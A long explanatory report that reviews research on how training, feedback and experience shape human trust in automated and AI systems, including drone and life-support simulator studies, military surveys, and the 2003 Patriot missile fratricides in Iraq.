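The students who got the information matched their trust to each drone much better, but their answers were only slightly more accurate. Shaw concluded that the better-matched trust had not improved performance. One possible reason is that a student who knows which drone to doubt knows which photographs to open, but still has to recognise a vehicle in 2.5 seconds. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figures on trust from the effect of the feedback, because the students got both together.

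### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Instructors can stage failures during training so that trainees have a reason to check the machine and know what a failure looks like. A warning that the machine may fail is easy to forget after an hour of watching it work.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared training that included staged failures of a computer aid with training that only warned the aid could fail. The researchers had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Everyone received the warning. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group and missed two of the ten for the other.

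In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached a dangerous state, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in practice. The gap is large, although the groups were so small that 18 percent means two people. The gap disappeared when the aid missed another fault later in the test, because by then the first group had learned from a real failure what the second group had already learned safely in training.

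Seeing failures also made the students do more work. In quiet periods, those who had experienced missed faults called up about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for the others. One person watching a single life-support system can manage the extra checking, but an operator with ten vehicles might not be able to.

Experience with missed faults did not teach students to doubt the aid's diagnoses. At the end of the test, the aid correctly raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair. The error was about equally common in both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their research group that found the reverse. Trainees who had met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

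Bahner and colleagues consider this specificity desirable, since a fault in one function is not a good reason to distrust another. It means more work for instructors, because each function that might fail needs its own practice. Instructors can only stage failures that somebody has thought of, so trainees have little protection against unforeseen ones.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a later version of the same simulation with 88 engineering students. Half of them received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it produced a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this later false diagnosis (20 percent), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5 percent). The number of correct diagnoses before it made no significant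 difference.

An early failure cut students' trust in the aid sharply. Trust then recovered slowly as the aid kept getting things right, but the students' checking hardly changed over the same period. They looked at about 97 percent of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92 percent among students who had seen no failure. An instructor who looked only at trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

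A much larger recent experiment confirms part of this, that watching a machine fail makes people less keen to rely on it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool turn written requests into diagrams, with errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of cases. The more errors people saw, the less they were willing to pay to use the tool. This result doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes, so it doesn't replace the small life-support studies on that point.

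### Practising verification

Trainees can also practise verification, which means checking the machine's answer against independent evidence before acting on it. The instructor teaches them which readings to consult for each kind of answer. Repetition is supposed to make this a habit that trainees keep even after a long run of correct answers.

Another experiment in the same paper by Manzey and colleagues showed how such a habit can fail. In it, 56 students learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test on the procedures. The researchers then gave 42 of them an aid and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. These students looked up an average of 93.5 percent of the readings they needed, but 18 of the 42 still followed the aid's first false diagnosis. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the task was well within the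 students' ability.

Of the 18 who followed the bad advice, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking in what they showed.

They tested the idea on the 88 students by stopping the simulation right after the final decision and asking what each student had just read. Eleven students had followed the false diagnosis, and five of those had made every necessary check. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly, because they had kept up the routine of checking without paying attention. Three of them said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower.

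An instructor therefore can't grade verification from a log of which screens the trainee opened. It would be better to stop the exercise now and then, as these researchers did, and ask the trainee what the reading was and whether it fits the machine's answer. Every student in both experiments had practised checking, so the experiments show that practice isn't enough, but not how much it helped.

Students also skipped the most laborious checks first. To confirm the most complex faults, they had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Students with the most automated aid, which also carried out the repair, did fewer of these checks than students with simpler aids. When the aid was switched off at the end, they also stabilised the system by hand slightly less well than they had at the beginning, while students with simpler aids had improved. Crews that are small because a machine does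 nearly everything may therefore most need practice at checking the machine and taking over from it.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The drop from 20 to 4.5 percent that Manzey and colleagues reported two years later suggests that training can reduce it, at least for a kind of failure the trainee has already encountered. Recent work gives no reason to expect a broader effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several ways to improve users' decisions, including displays of the AI's confidence and questions that prompted users to think critically about its suggestions. Users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

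### Training the team to communicate

Some autonomous systems fill a crew position and exchange messages with the human crew. When such a system misinterprets something, its human teammates may be able to correct it by sending the right information at the right time. Communication training tries to get people to send the information a teammate will need before the teammate asks.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared this with training aimed at trust. The US Office of Naval Research funded the study, in which 30 three-member crews flew a simulated drone. In each crew, two participants aged 18 to 33 served as navigator and photographer. They believed that the third member, the pilot, was a computer program. The pilot was really a researcher in another room following a script (a "Wizard of Oz" design),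 so the "program" could fail on schedule.

The crew had to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator sent the pilot each target and any limits on the route. The pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed that suited the camera. The photographer then took the picture and told the others whether it was good enough to move on.

Each crew had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, with ten crews in each version of the training:

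- **Control training** covered the controls, the roles and the basic procedure.
- **Calibration training** added a warning that the pilot was still in development, was prone to mistakes and would need persistence. During practice the pilot was once slow to answer, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning.
- **Coordination training** encouraged crews to share essential information. In practice the pilot also set an example, sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The researchers hoped that the others would pick up its rhythm, an effect known as entrainment.

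The crews then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer losing flight data or the ability to send messages to the pilot. Others were failures of the pilot itself. It twice misunderstood messages, and in a simulated cyberattack it flew toward an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course. Crews usually had seven minutes to overcome a failure and get a good photograph.

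Johnson and colleagues had predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with failures of the pilot. Neither prediction held.

| Result, compared with control training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of photographing targets | Faster | No significant difference |
| Pilot failures overcome | More | No improvement |
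| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Information sent relative to information requested | Higher | No significant difference |
| Final agreement with "I trusted the pilot" | No significant difference | Higher |

Coordination crews did not photograph targets significantly faster than calibration crews, so the study doesn't establish which training is better on that measure. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that with only ten crews in each group, the study could have missed real differences.

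The evidence that the training affected trust comes from a single question. After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. The calibration crews' ratings stayed about the same and ended higher than those of either other group. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference between the groups. The training may have shaped participants' overall impression of the pilot without changing their more detailed beliefs about it.

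The benefits of coordination training may not last without refreshers. In *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2020), a conference paper on the same three kinds of training, Johnson and colleagues reported that crews trained in coordination volunteered information more often than the others, but that this effect seemed to fade over time. The whole experiment, including the training, took about seven hours.

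### Why steadier trust did not bring better performance

The calibration crews could do little with their steadier trust. Trust affects results mainly by changing whether operators rely on the machine or do something else. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so a crew that doubted it could either keep working with it or give up. The sergeant who distrusts the convoy's trucks but has no drivers is in a similar position. Johnson and colleagues give the same explanation for their results and expect calibrated trust to matter more where an operator has an alternative.

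Crews can also expect a machine to fail without knowing how to recover. The calibration crews had practised only one remedy, resending a message. The coordination crews had practised giving the pilot information promptly, which it needed when it misunderstood them. They overcame more of its failures, even though they ended up trusting it less than the calibration crews did.

Coordination training had a weakness too, because it drilled only the normal procedure. To overcome an equipment failure, a crew usually had to get information from an unusual source, for example by having the navigator pass on the photographer's messages. In perturbation training, instructors deliberately disrupt the normal procedure, and earlier research had found that this prepares all-human crews for new conditions. Johnson and colleagues recommend studying how to combine it with the other two methods.

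The calibration crews' trust may also not have been calibrated, even though their ratings stayed level while the pilot went from a mission without failures to several missions with them. A crew could give steady ratings because it had understood the pilot's limits from the beginning, or because it excused every failure on the grounds that the program was "still in development". To tell which was true, researchers would have to compare trust in each of the pilot's functions with how often that function worked.

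Shaw found a similar separation between trust and performance when trying to build trust through teamwork. Sixty people played a missile-defence game designed for training US Navy personnel. The researchers asked some to treat their partner, human or automated, as a teammate and others to treat it as a tool. The teammate groups reported more trust but played no better. In a second experiment, also with 60 people, some participants set goals and clarified roles before the game, while others played an unrelated cooperative game. The groups that set goals and clarified roles reported more trust and scored higher. Agreeing on who does what could improve a team's score whether or not anyone trusts the machine more, so the higher trust may have been a by-product.

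### Feedback on one's own reliance

Trainees who rely on a machine badly may not realise it, because a single percentage of correct answers mixes their mistakes with the machine's. Feedback can separate the two. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a scoring method that would suit a training course. Participants answer on their own before seeing the AI's answer, and only cases where the two answers differ are scored. In these cases, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the person rejects.

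Suppose a trainee disagrees with the machine 30 times, and the machine is right in 20 of those cases and wrong in 10. The trainee switches to the machine's answer in 12 of the 20 and in 7 of the 10. Under-reliance is then 8 out of 20, or 40 percent, and over-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. Advice to "trust it more" would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. The trainee needs a better way to tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones.

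*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score can give a false impression of better calibration. Participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75 percent of cases. Some also saw explanations, separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, or both. The share of cases in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice rose from 61.8 percent with plain advice to 66.9 percent with both additions. The score rose because the richer displays made people follow the AI more often and the AI was usually right, but people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong.

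Across the experiment, participants rejected the AI's advice in about 28 percent of the cases where it was right and followed it in about 61 percent of those where it was wrong. Someone who accepted all of the advice would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than participants in even the best group. Checking the AI therefore took labour and made the results worse in this task. A military commander might still want the checks if a rare wrong answer could kill someone, but would need operators who were much better at spotting it.

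Prompt feedback does seem to help people adjust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned the correct answer after every question. Within a few rounds, they were adjusting their reliance on an AI language model to match its accuracy. This fits what happened to the students in the life-support simulation after they saw the aid fail. However, the researchers point out that such quick, clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, and they expect people to find it harder to calibrate their trust without it.

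Military operators often get no feedback on whether the system was right. A drone operator who accepts a "friendly" label may never learn whether the vehicle was friendly. In a training simulator, the instructor knows the truth and can reveal it after each decision, along with the trainee's scores for over-reliance and under-reliance. Shaw's informed students received similar feedback and still hardly performed better, so instructors should score the decisions as well as the trust ratings.

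### From a day in the laboratory to a military posting

Shaw tested how students behave when they have more to lose than is usual in a laboratory. Each of 30 participants received $50 and used four drones to keep enemies out of a no-fly zone, while an automated partner with four drones covered a neighbouring area. Participants who scored too low lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Those with $40 at risk intervened in the partner's area more often, even though destroying one type of enemy there earned 30 points if the participant did it and 50 if the partner did. The high-stakes group let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher.

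Shaw treats the extra interventions as a sign of lower trust. People could also trust the partner just as much but step in sooner because they would lose more from a miss, as the threshold formula for acting on an alarm implies. Either way, if operators step in more often when they are in danger, a crew size based on their behaviour in a safe simulator will be too small. Losing $40 is far less serious than losing a life, and 30 people are too few to estimate how large the effect would be.

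Failures were also far more common in these experiments than most forces would accept in service. Johnson and colleagues' crews faced one every 20 minutes on average after the first mission, and Bahner and colleagues' aid mishandled 3 of the 14 faults in the test. By contrast, slides from a US National Academies event give 0.1 percent as an example of a failure rate so low that the typical user never sees a failure. Failures that rare would hardly ever occur in a short session, so researchers have to stage them, and participants have good reason to expect another soon. These experiments don't show whether a soldier who saw a staged failure in training would still be checking properly after a year without one.

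Manzey and colleagues recognise that over-reliance and loss of skill normally develop over months or years, whereas their experiments had to reproduce them within hours. They think they may have underestimated how much manual skill people lose. Their engineering students resembled trainee plant operators fairly well, but soldiers work under orders, get tired, and may have a commander who wants the machine used. Studies with serving personnel can test the effects of some of these differences.

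None of the simulator experiments gave operators more vehicles after training. Shaw's students always had four drones, and Johnson and colleagues gave each crew one. A force that hopes to reduce crew sizes through training would need to add vehicles until performance falls, and see whether trained operators can handle more than untrained ones before that happens.

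## Simulator studies and surveys of military personnel

Researchers have also studied pilots, drone operators, infantry and officer cadets. People who know the job may react to a faulty machine differently from students. Military personnel are hard to recruit, so most of these studies are small, and those that found no effect could easily have missed one.

### One bad drone among four

Shaw's uninformed students trusted four drones about equally, although only one performed badly. Researchers call this the pull-down or contagion effect, in which one unit's failures lower trust in others that are working well.

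The effect could increase the number of operators needed. An operator who visits each of 10 vehicles for 1 minute in every 10 is already working the full 10 minutes. If the operator stops trusting one vehicle and returns to it after 3 minutes instead of 9, the total work rises to 11.5 minutes in every 10. If the distrust spreads to all 10 vehicles, it rises to 25 minutes, which is too much for two people.

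In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. Dolan (2024) describes the study in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Slides that Mator and Piper prepared while the study was under way, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, give more detail on the procedure.

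Each pilot flew six missions with four drones in a cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to strike an important ground target, then rated trust and mental effort.

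One drone's lagging did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. The faulty drone took more mental effort than the reliable ones. Pilots also reported less effort when they trusted a drone more, though this could mean either that trust reduces effort or that people trust machines that give them little trouble. In some missions the researchers gave the drones two different type names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this helped pilots distinguish between them, but it made no noticeable difference.

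Dolan credits the pilots' experience, but no inexperienced group flew the same missions, so the study can't show that experience was the reason. The error itself may explain the result, since it was mild and easy to see, and someone told the pilot about it if necessary. Shaw's students could also tell good drones from bad once they had accuracy figures and feedback. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons has said that other researchers need to repeat the study with other groups.

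### Marines who believed they had taught a robot

Another way to build trust is interactive machine learning, which lets operators shape the machine's behaviour. People may better understand a robot they have taught. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested this idea on 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina.

Every Marine first played a video game made for training (a "serious game"), in which they drove a small ground robot through hallways, rooms and a courtyard. Nineteen Marines believed the robot was learning from how they played, and a diagram of a neural network on their screen changed after each exercise. The other 21 played the same game to learn what the robot could do. Each Marine then used the real robot to scout a building before sending in a squad. At the same time, they had to count red blocks on a second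 screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other work.

The Marines could choose remote control or a supposedly autonomous mode in which a hidden researcher drove the robot, as in Johnson and colleagues' drone experiment. For the "teaching" group, the driver copied each Marine's habits from the game, such as how fast they crossed the courtyard and whether they stopped to inspect a box. When a Marine chose remote control, the researchers pretended the controller would not connect, so everyone used the autonomous mode.

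In the teaching group, 12 of 19 Marines chose the autonomous mode, compared with 9 of 21 in the other group. That gap could easily be due to chance. Trust scores averaged 4.79 out of 7 in the teaching group and 4.96 in the other, and both groups glanced at the robot's video about 37 times. The only significant difference was in time spent on the game, which was about 19 minutes for the teaching group and 15 for the other.

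Yurkovich suggests that the extra time and the trend in choices may mean users prefer a robot they have trained. A simpler explanation is that people take more care over a game when they think a machine is learning from it. No machine learning took place, so the experiment tested only the effect of believing one had taught the robot. It also included no planned robot failures, so it couldn't show whether either group would have noticed one. Bad weather and the Marines' training schedule cut the sample below the planned 50.

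GovExec's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a paper that Yurkovich presented at a defence industry conference in 2020. The paper has the same title as the thesis and contains the same passages, so it reports the same experiment and adds no second set of results.

### Attitudes, actions and timing

Researchers measure trust in several ways, and the results don't always agree. A questionnaire records the operator's attitude, usually after the mission. It is inexpensive and can cover each of the system's functions separately, but operators may not remember how they felt or may give the answer they think their commander wants.

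Observed reliance, such as accepting a label or choosing the autonomous mode, is closer to what a planner needs to know. But it can mislead when the operator has no alternative, as with the sergeant who was short of drivers.

Intervention timing is how long the operator waits before stepping in. If two operators each take over from a drifting drone once, one after 5 seconds and the other after 40, a count of takeovers would score them the same. The slower operator may have trusted the drone more, or may just have been busy with another drone. Researchers also need to know exactly when the drone began to drift, which is much easier in a simulator than in service.

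Yurkovich used eye tracking and treated fewer glances at the robot as a sign of trust, but suspected that the teaching group kept looking to see the results of their teaching. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tracked pilots' eyes and heads during live combat manoeuvres in which software appeared to fly the aircraft. A system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autopilot and their other tasks raised performance and trust and reduced workload. If a small crew's main difficulty is knowing when to look at the machine, an aid like this may help more than a lecture on trust.

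### Twenty-two drone operators and a null result

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tried to produce high and low trust so that later studies could test how fatigue and other conditions affect it. Their 22 participants were US Army operators of the Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. In a one-hour simulated mission, each operator searched a busy civilian area for an important target while an automated aid reported possible enemy armoured vehicles. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest, and its errors were false alarms.

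Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. The researchers had expected a large difference, about one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals' scores vary), but found less than a fifth of that.

Operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, so they had noticed something. They also agreed more strongly with the statement "When I am uncertain about a decision, I believe the system rather than myself." When Wilson and colleagues accounted for fatigue, trust again differed between the groups, most of all among the most tired operators. But that analysis divided 22 people into six groups, averaging fewer than four people each. Researchers who try enough questions and adjustments will usually find a difference somewhere, so these results are better treated as ideas to test in the next study.

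The researchers also planned to test 34 operators but had fewer because of the COVID-19 pandemic. With 11 people in each group, a standard statistical test would have about a 40% chance of missing even the large effect they expected.

If the null result is real, the questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect a change in trust, and better ones would be needed. It is also possible that the operators' trust hardly changed although the aid's accuracy did, which Lee and See would call poor resolution and which would require better training.

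The operators' behaviour might have shown which was right, but they had orders to verify every alert, so even someone who trusted the aid completely was supposed to check. The researchers planned to count how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets, but reported no results for this. A better test would let operators skip checks they thought unnecessary, and make each check take time away from the main search.

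### Building a questionnaire for weapons

General questionnaires may also contain the wrong questions for soldiers. An item such as "the system is dependable" does not mention shooting a comrade by mistake. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025) describe a US Army effort to write a questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, the Army's officer academy, they wrote questions that compared the machine with a "battle buddy". The questions covered staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision.

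The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop wargame to live firing with armed drones and a four-legged robot. In one exercise, members of a platoon answered questions before training on an attack drone, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. This design can show whether training moves trust in the right direction if someone also records how well the drone performed at each stage. Higher trust after the live-fire event would be a bad sign, because all three drones broke and only four of the six soldiers assigned to the robot could finish a round of practice before it malfunctioned.

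Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. If all the questions had measured trust, most answers should have moved together, but they formed four groups. Three concerned whether the machine follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. In the fourth, answers to positive statements about trust ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They blamed some confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once.

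Better wording may solve the problem. But soldiers may also not have one overall level of trust in a weapon, and may believe both that it will follow commands and that it is dangerous. If so, a single score would hide these separate judgments, which are what an instructor most needs to know.

### Asking during the mission

A questionnaire at the end of a mission can't show when trust changed. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) asked 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience to rate their trust from 1 to 5 on a cockpit tablet as they flew. The tablet blinked if they went 45 seconds without answering. CAE, a company that sells military training, paid for the study and employs both researchers.

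Participants sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. Each mission had five radar signals, some real and some decoys, and a tablet displayed a confidence score for each. A score above 80 percent counted as advice to attack. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

Average trust was 3.8 in missions where the advice was always or mostly good and 2.4 where it was always or mostly bad, so the ratings did reflect large differences in quality. Trust stayed low in a mission that began with three bad recommendations and ended with two good ones, and Scielzo and Lin think this shows that first impressions dominated. But most of the advice in that mission was bad, so a low average would be likely even if first impressions had no special weight.

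The researchers also hoped to find a physical sign of trust, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and most of the data other than heart rate was lost. The pilots' heart rates changed slightly around the moments when they learned whether they had been right, but this could reflect surprise or excitement as easily as trust.

### What officers say they would trust

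Surveys can reach senior officers, who rarely have time for simulator studies and who will decide how much supervision a machine gets. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the Army used in a large war, and rated their trust in each one. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the system's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the rating.

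On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, but 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. The officers' trust depended little on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia also had it.

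*Trust but verify*, an earlier summary (Lushenko, 2024), described service members as questioning the merits of working in teams with machines. But most of the average ratings were above the neutral point of 0.5, so mild, conditional trust is a fairer description.

Some of those conditions, such as a treaty, have little to do with whether the machine will perform as expected. The officers seem to have been partly rating how far they approved of a system, which is closer to what Wood calls moral trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but the officers only gave opinions in the survey and did not have to use any system.

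GovExec reports that a significant majority of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen surveyed would be unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. Danger may also affect preferences. According to Lushenko, a 2019 study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire.

Officers' preference for shared control could limit crew savings. The largest savings would come from machines that nobody has to watch, but officers trust these machines least. If commanders act on such views, they will assign people to supervise the machines even if engineers consider this unnecessary.

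### Whether stated trust predicts use

Someone who claims to distrust AI may still follow its advice under time pressure. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment that measured both attitudes and behaviour among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

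For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

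The two groups had almost the same trust scores, yet the cadets were less than half as likely to switch to wrong advice. The estimates in the bottom row adjust for practice scores, age, sex, beliefs about AI and background knowledge of it, none of which predicted who would make the mistake. A force that used this trust questionnaire to identify the people most at risk of automation bias would be choosing more or less at random.

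Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The cadets' figure is hard to interpret because the AI was right in only about half of the trials. If the 44.4 percent is a share of all trials, cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes many trials in which cadets had no answer to change because their first one already matched the advice.

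In the other studies, the link between stated trust and use was weak or hard to interpret. In Yurkovich's study, Marines who chose the autonomous mode later gave it an average trust score of 5.04, compared with 4.69 from those who had wanted remote control, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yurkovich also describes an experiment by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder in which people more often chose search plans from software that a person had helped to train, yet trusted those plans less.

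Scielzo and Lin found a moderate correlation of 0.48 (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one) between how much people said they trusted the advice on a questionnaire after each mission and how often they had followed it. But the analysis combined missions with good and bad advice. Good advice would make people both follow it more and trust it more, so the correlation could appear even if trust had no influence on what they did. Trust ratings given during the missions were not significantly related to performance.

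These results give planners little reason to base crew sizes on surveys. General opinions about AI seem to predict very little. Answers about a specific system, given after people have used it, may predict more, but planners still have to compare them with what the operators did.

### Experience and deference

In the nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching a machine's mistakes, by giving them the confidence to use it without enough knowledge to doubt it.

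The West Point results partly fit this curve, because the cadets knew more about AI and made fewer errors. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training may be responsible, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets came from one selective institution and took the test in 2025, while the comparison group came from nine countries and took it in 2022. In the combined sample, knowledge of AI did not predict mistakes once the researchers separated cadets from the public.

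The cadets did respond to evidence about reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still being tested. The matched sample of the public made almost no distinction between the two cases. An instructor could build on this by giving operators a test record for each machine and teaching them how to read it.

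Flying experience may have a different effect from knowledge of AI. In Scielzo and Lin's study, the pilots were more inclined than the novices to trust technology in general, averaging 3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point scale. The pilots were also 17 years older on average, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of flying experience.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Long experience with one dependable system may therefore be the riskiest kind, because an operator who knows the job well has still had very little practice at catching that system's errors.

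## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the retraining that followed

US Army air-defence crews went into the 2003 invasion of Iraq with great confidence in Patriot, which detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army later changed how it trained Patriot crews, and researchers followed those changes for years. This makes it a rare case in which we can see how an army tried to correct over-trust after it had led to deaths.

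### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where the crew watches symbols showing how the computer has classified each track. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threatening targets but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

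Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded air where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, also objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing. Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

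When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. After the war, the Army was convinced that Patriot had performed very well, and President George H. W. Bush said it had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles. A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that the true figure was no more than 4 of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). If the investigators were right, much of the confidence that crews inherited in the 1990s was based on overstated results.

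### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the pattern Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.

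The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed both men on board.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters for training because a crew with a minute might check the track's height and speed and call another unit, while a crew with ten seconds can do little more than accept or reject the computer's label. The British board of inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed.

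### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target before firing.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised engagements from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to be prepared to fire. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer fired as soon as a launcher became ready. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

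There was no ballistic missile to hit. This type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home, White had named American Patriots as one of the main dangers over Iraq.

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the operators believed they had detected a real missile threatening US forces, and that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. If so, they trusted a false track too much. In Hawley's account, by contrast, the tactical director did not mean to fire, and the fatal mistake was about what the controls would do. More scepticism about tracks would help with the first problem, but a clearer control would do more for the second.

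The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said the case did not warrant disciplinary action.

### Two shots out of eleven

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were fratricides, the military term for killing one's own side.

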